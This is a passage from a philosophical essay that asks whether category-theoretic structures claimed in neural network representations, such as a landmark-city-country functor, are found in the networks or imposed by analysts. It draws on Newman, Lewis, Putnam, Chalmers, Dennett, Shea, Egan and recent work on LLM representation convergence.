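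In category theory, "participates in" means "has exactly one arrow to", and "equivalent" means "isomorphic". In Phillips's example, the property is being a set whose elements each have a lover and a beloved, and the universal is the product, the set of all four pairs that can be formed from John and Mary. The product also has the property, since each pair has a lover and a beloved. A universal of this kind is therefore always an example of its own property, much as Plato's Beauty is supposed to be beautiful. For colimits, the arrows run the other way, from the universal to the other solutions.

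This connection does not imply that networks will converge. A universal property determines an object only within one category, so two networks could both contain exact colimits and still differ because the colimits belong to different categories. All networks could also share a structure that has no universal property. For example, common words could have longer vectors than rare ones in every model.

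### Newman's argument

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the external world. Two systems have the same structure if we can match their members one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their counterparts in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with one dot per person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other.

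Newman's argument has four steps:

1. If we know only structure, all we can say about the world is that some relation R gives it a certain structure W.
2. Take any collection with as many members as W has dots, and match members to dots in any way.
3. Let R hold between two members exactly when a line joins their dots.
4. R gives the collection the structure W, so the statement in step 1 is true of every collection of the right size.

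The claim that some relation among a network's vectors has the structure of the parish register is just as easy to satisfy. The register lists seven people, so any seven different vectors will do. We can match each vector with a person and call one vector the "mother" of another whenever the register lists the first person as the second's mother. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, we should have to discover facts about the world by observation, but here we need to observe only how many vectors there are, and the rest follows by logic.

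Newman calls relations like R, which hold only by virtue of a list, "fictitious", and shows that excluding them does not solve the problem. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and the required structure joins a to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure. This relation is trivial but not fictitious, so Russell would have to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman saw no way to do this when all we know about the relations is which things they connect.

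Newman accepted that some claims about structure have content. The important ones, he wrote, concern "the structure set up in A by a given, definite, relation". To make such a claim, Russell would need direct knowledge of at least one relation between things nobody perceives. Researchers who study networks can read every activation and weight, so they can specify a relation, such as the distance between two vectors, before they match the network to a theory's structure.

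Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment that shows the difference between finding structure and imposing it. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten classes between a vision model and a language model without any paired examples. They tried all 3,628,800 possible matchings and chose the one that made the two models' internal geometries agree best, which got up to 100 per cent of the classes right. If the geometry contained no information beyond the number of classes, all the matchings would have fitted equally well.

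Newman's argument therefore defeats the claim that some functor exists from the landmark category into the model's vectors, but not the researcher's claim, which specifies the vectors and requires one linear map per arrow. If the researcher allowed maps of any kind, the argument would apply again, much as in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps.

### Natural properties

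This defence needs a reason to accept linear maps and reject lists. The philosopher David Lewis offered a general one in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), his reply to Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any theory is true if only the theory itself determines what its words refer to. Lewis notes that Newman had anticipated Putnam's argument.

Lewis answers that most classes of things are miscellaneous, and only a minority follow real similarities and differences in nature. Other things being equal, the right interpretation of a language assigns its words the most natural candidate meanings. Naturalness is a matter of degree. Someone can refer to an object made up of the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe, but it is a poor candidate for a word's meaning.

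In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) applies the idea to an example from Saul Kripke. "Quadding" gives the same results as adding for small numbers, but gives 5 if any number exceeds a certain bound. Someone who has only added small numbers has done nothing that rules out quadding. Lewis holds that this person intends to add, because all cases of adding are alike, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction".

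A fitted functor raises the same problem. If the direct map matched "is in the country" for every landmark tested, it would also match "is in the country, or is in Peru if nobody has tested it yet". Further tests can rule out any one rival of this kind, but not all of them. By Lewis's standard, the ordinary relation is the default interpretation.

Some philosophers reject this standard because they think ranking properties by naturalness mistakenly projects human concerns onto the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes. Even if the ranking is objective, it's unclear which maps between vectors are natural. Linear maps are simple for mathematicians, but networks also use ReLU units and attention, and a network could store information about a city in a non-linear form that its later layers can easily use. It might be better to accept the maps that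 the network's later layers can compute. The choice would then depend less on what the researcher finds simple, although someone would still have to decide how many layers the map may use.

Putnam answers that any such constraint is just more theory, whose words need interpreting too. Lewis replies that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint, not merely make a statement of it come out true. A similar distinction applies to tests on networks. A paper can state that the landmark functor is causal, but swapping Paris for Rome in the network tests that claim, because the swap can fail to have the predicted effect.

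### Putnam's rock

Putnam published a different argument in 1988, about computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out and replies to it. It concerns machines that move between a finite number of states according to fixed rules, without any input:

1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it.
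2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes, and let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of states that the rock passes through in each minute.
3. Take a machine that alternates between states A and B. Let a mean "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and let b mean "in s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a while the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, so the rock implements the machine.

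The same method works for any other machine without inputs. If this were enough to implement a computation, we would learn nothing about a network by discovering that it implements a particular one.

Chalmers argues that implementation depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. In different weather, the rock might have left state a without entering state b. The machine may also have states that it did not visit between 12:00 and 12:07, and the rock needs matching transitions for those too. Many people object instead that a and b are unnatural states. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

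Chalmers then shows that these requirements are still too weak. If the rock contains a clock, which goes through a sequence of states reliably, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, then it meets both requirements for every machine without inputs. For machines with inputs, a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every machine that has the same input–output behaviour. For example, suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second.

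Transformers also map different texts to different vectors, so correct answers and distinct vectors are not enough to show that a model gets from the Eiffel Tower to France by way of Paris.

Chalmers solves the problem by describing the machine's state as a list of parts that can vary independently and requiring a separate physical region for each part. Changing one part must have the right effect whatever values the other parts have. Interchange interventions test this kind of requirement. Swapping Paris for Rome should change the answer about the country but not the answer about the height of the tower.

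Requiring separate regions is too strict for most networks. In the task about matching pairs, no group of units corresponded to the algorithm's variables, although rotating the vectors revealed them. Chalmers mentions other possible ways of dividing the state. But a rule that allows rotations needs a reason to exclude more flexible maps, so the question of which descriptions are natural comes up again, this time about how to divide a state into parts. If rotations are acceptable, the landmark functor passes Chalmers's test, because when the researcher changed the city, the country changed as predicted.

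*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open system implements the sequence of states a machine goes through on a single run of a program. This may matter for theories that link consciousness to computation, if only what actually happens can affect experience. It matters less here, because the claimed functor covers all landmarks and a single run involves only one or a few.

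### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett proposed another standard in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. A pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item, even if the description needs some corrections. The pattern can be real before anyone notices it.

To apply this to the landmark functor, imagine describing the model's answers about countries to someone who already has the landmarks' vectors. If there are 200 equally common countries, a plain list needs about 7.6 bits per landmark. Suppose the direct map works on vectors compressed to 50 dimensions. It then has 2,550 parameters, including the constants, and takes 20,400 bits at 8 bits each. The description must also identify and correct the landmarks that the map gets wrong. The total lengths in bits are:

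| Landmarks | Plain list | Map that is right for 90%, with corrections | Map for shuffled answers that is right for 1%, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,600 | 21,600 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | 76,400 | 32,700 | 96,900 |

For 10,000 landmarks, using the map shortens the description by more than half, so the map captures a real pattern by Dennett's standard. For 1,000 landmarks, the map fails that standard because it is longer than the list it replaces. The researcher can choose how many landmarks to test, but not how many the model can place correctly.

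By this standard, the same data can contain several real patterns. A simpler map with more errors might give an equally short description, and Dennett would accept both. The landmark functor would then be real without being the only correct description of the model. The standard also doesn't require the network to use the pattern, so a functor could meet it and still fail the test of swapping Paris for Rome.

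### What the vectors are about

Even if the maps and their composition are really in the network, they might not be about landmarks and cities. A theory of meaning has to explain what makes one part of a vector stand for Paris.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why the cause of an internal state isn't enough to settle what the state stands for. If a fox in poor light causes the same state as a dog, the state might mean "dog", and the fox caused an error, or it might mean "dog or fox", and there was no error. Jerry Fodor made this "disjunction problem" well known. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution that avoids assuming some meaning from the start.

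Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to convergence between networks. Similarity scores can show that two models organise items in the same way, but not what any vector stands for. If both models confuse Paris in Texas with Paris in France, their similarity score may be perfect even though the vector in each stands for "either Paris".

Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* links content to successful behaviour. An internal state can correlate with something in the world, or a set of states can have the same structure as something in the world. Such a relation is exploitable if the system's processing can use it. The state's content comes from the exploitable relation that explains how the system achieves results that evolution, learning or design has stabilised. For example, some cells in a rat's brain are active in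 particular places, and connections between the cells correspond to distances between the places. If the rat uses these connections to plan routes, they represent the layout. This also answers Newman's objection, because a correspondence that someone constructs by matching items to a list plays no part in the system's success.

On Shea's account, the landmark functor is a real representation if the model uses it to get answers right and if training preserved it for that reason. Swapping Paris for Rome is evidence for the first condition. A researcher could test the second by checking whether the functor develops across partly trained versions of the model as their answers improve. A parasite feature would not count as a real representation, because the model does not need it for correct answers.

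What the representation is about depends on what counts as success, which in ordinary training is predicting text. If most texts placed a landmark in the wrong city, training would reward the model for repeating the mistake. The functor might therefore represent where people say landmarks are rather than their actual locations.

On Shea's account, what a network's vectors stand for also depends on the network's history, whereas the categorical structure depends only on its current state. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact copy of a person. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that this "Swampman" would have no settled content at first but could acquire it by learning from feedback. Similarly, a network's random starting weights could in principle happen to equal those of a trained model. That network would pass every test for the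 landmark functor, but on Shea's account its vectors would not yet stand for anything definite.

In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Frances Egan separates the mathematical function that a system computes from the everyday content that theorists assign to its states. She calls this content a "gloss", which connects the mathematics to the task the theorist wants to explain. For instance, part of the visual system computes where light intensity changes sharply, and we call it an edge detector because such changes usually come from the edges of objects. In a world where those changes came from something else, it would compute the same function without detecting edges.

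On this account, the landmark functor's vectors, the maps between them and their composition are part of the network's mathematics, while the labels Landmark, City and Country are part of the gloss. The theorist still can't choose the labels freely, because the labels must help explain what the model does well. If we called the middle object "River", the map from the Eiffel Tower would seem to give a wrong answer, and we couldn't explain why the model's answers about countries are correct.

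Shea and Egan could agree about the result of every experiment on the model, but they would disagree about whether its vectors would stand for cities if no theorist had interpreted them. If Egan is right, a category-theoretic theory could describe the model's calculations correctly, but part of what counts as meaning in the theory would come from the people who apply it.

### When the user supplies the meaning

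Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the user supplies the meaning of a model's output. They use the category of sets and relations. A relation, unlike a function, can link one item to several others or to none, which suits ambiguous questions and random outputs.

They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions about the world. On the human route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt and interprets the string of tokens the model produces. The results can differ, but the model's answer is sound if the human route also yields every proposition in it. For example, if the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water as the inputs of photosynthesis, the answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is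 unsound because soil is not among the inputs the human route gives.

The paper uses this framework to discuss the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for. People connect "snow" with snow by seeing and touching it, and by being accountable to others for what they say about it. Their texts then use words that already have meanings. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the problem instead of solving it, because the models process these texts and people interpret the results. In their diagram, an arrow from people to the world represents experience, and the model's route does not include this arrow.

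The diagram can't establish this conclusion, because Floridi and colleagues decided which arrows to draw. Someone who thinks that texts carry information about the world could add an arrow from the world to the texts, which would connect the world to the model's training. Floridi and colleagues consider the view that some of a model's internal states track things in the world. They reply that any such tracking depends on connections that human authors had already made. This is a philosophical argument, and its strength doesn't depend on the diagram.

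The framework also leaves out the network's internal workings. It would treat a model with the landmark functor the same as a lookup table that gives the same answers. It does include a universal property, a "right Kan extension", which here is the largest relation from prompts to propositions that is always sound. Suppose someone asks, "What is the capital of Georgia?" The answer is Atlanta if they mean the American state and Tbilisi if they mean the country. No single city is right in both cases, so the largest sound relation gives no city. This relation exists whatever the model has learned. Refusing to answer always counts as sound, as Floridi and colleagues point out, so a model that refused every question would always be sound.

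Some researchers who apply category theory to how people use models anticipate the objection that it adds only notation. They answer that it clarifies what people disagree about when they use words such as "understanding", and makes the account easier to extend, for instance to probabilities. These are good reasons for using category theory to describe how people use models, but they aren't evidence that it describes anything inside a model.

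### A relational reading of convergence

Separately trained networks organise items in similar ways, which may seem surprising if people supply the meanings. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, they do so because they are all approaching the same model of reality. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics of the hypothesis, but argues that the Platonic philosophy does not follow from them.

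The argument is that the mathematics concerns only relations between items. In Huh and colleagues' derivation, for example, the ideal representation depends only on how often things occur together. If people began to mention two things together twice as often, while mentioning each as often as before, the ideal inner product of their vectors would rise by ln 2, or about 0.69, even if the things themselves had not changed.

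*Reality and Practice* proposes an alternative based on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who connected the meaning of words with their use. On this view, categories are useful compressions whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Networks converge on a system of use, and their shared geometry is a snapshot of human practices, which keep changing.

The mathematics is compatible with this reading, but it does not rule out a realist one. The paper itself says that physical constraints shape human practices. For example, texts may stop mentioning phones and cords together because phones no longer have cords, so the change in use would reflect a change in the world. The derivation cannot settle which reading is right because it assumes that things occur together without explaining why.

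Ramidi and Scharp also accept that different networks share a geometry but reject the Platonic conclusion. They point out that training twice with the same method and data gives vectors that point in different directions but have the same relations to each other, so the information is in the relations. They consider several possible sources for this geometry, including the embedding methods, the way human brains process information, and the conditions under which people live on Earth. Only a structure that depended on none of these would be universal in a strong sense.

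A relational reading suits category theory, which identifies objects by their arrows. But most studies of convergence measure similarity, which is symmetric, so Paris is exactly as similar to France as France is to Paris. The relation "is in the country" holds in only one direction, so even complete convergence in similarity would not test the landmark functor in the second network.

### Choosing the category and leaving the result open

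A position between "found" and "imposed" is that the analyst chooses the category, the kind of map and the pass mark, while the network's vectors determine the result. Similarly, a person chooses whether to measure an object's length or weight, but the object determines the reading.

Newman's paper uses an analogy to explain Russell's reasoning about things that nobody can perceive, and the analogy fits this position well. A red pattern appears on a white screen wherever someone treats the screen. If the treated patches fit a set of concentric circles and are a fair sample, it is reasonable to infer that the circles continue across the rest of the screen. A researcher with a fitted functor can also check this kind of inference by testing new landmarks, which is like treating more of the screen.

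The claim that the structure is found in the network holds only if the same test can give different results for different networks. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, found such a difference in small networks. In networks trained to recognise faces, the relations between the categories of faces could vary from one network to another and did not always match intuitions about which faces are alike. In networks trained to classify colours, the relations were consistent and matched human judgements about colour. Townsend compared relations between representations in both cases, so the approach alone did not produce the agreement. Some of the agreement may come from the networks' inputs, because similar colours reflect similar mixtures of light, but the analyst did not supply that structure either.

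Other claims fail this condition. Copresheaves have coproducts for every language model, and Xiong's construction gives a complete lattice for any vectors. The analyst's choice of category guarantees both results before anyone examines the network, so this structure is imposed.

Cases in which two choices both pass but disagree are harder to judge. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the sparse autoencoder with nine features had a single feature for "blue square", but the one with six did not. One response is to include the choice in the claim. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and both statements are true. Similarly, "blue square" could be a combination relative to one set of objects and a basic object relative to another. But a theory of meaning would then describe only how the concept is built under a certain description.

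An experiment could sometimes decide between the two descriptions. The researcher copies the part of the vector for "blue" from a run about a blue square into a run about a red circle. If the network represents colour separately, it should answer as if the circle were blue, and copying the same part should also work for triangles. The nine-feature description has no part for "blue" alone, so it does not predict that one swap will work for every shape. If the swap works, the network's behaviour is evidence for the six-feature description, even though the researcher proposed both descriptions.

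The analyst still chooses the pass mark. Suppose the two-step route in the landmark functor ends nearest to the right country for 70 per cent of unseen landmarks. A researcher with a pass mark of 60 per cent would report a functor, and one with a pass mark of 80 per cent would not. Both would have measured the same 70 per cent, so they should report that figure.
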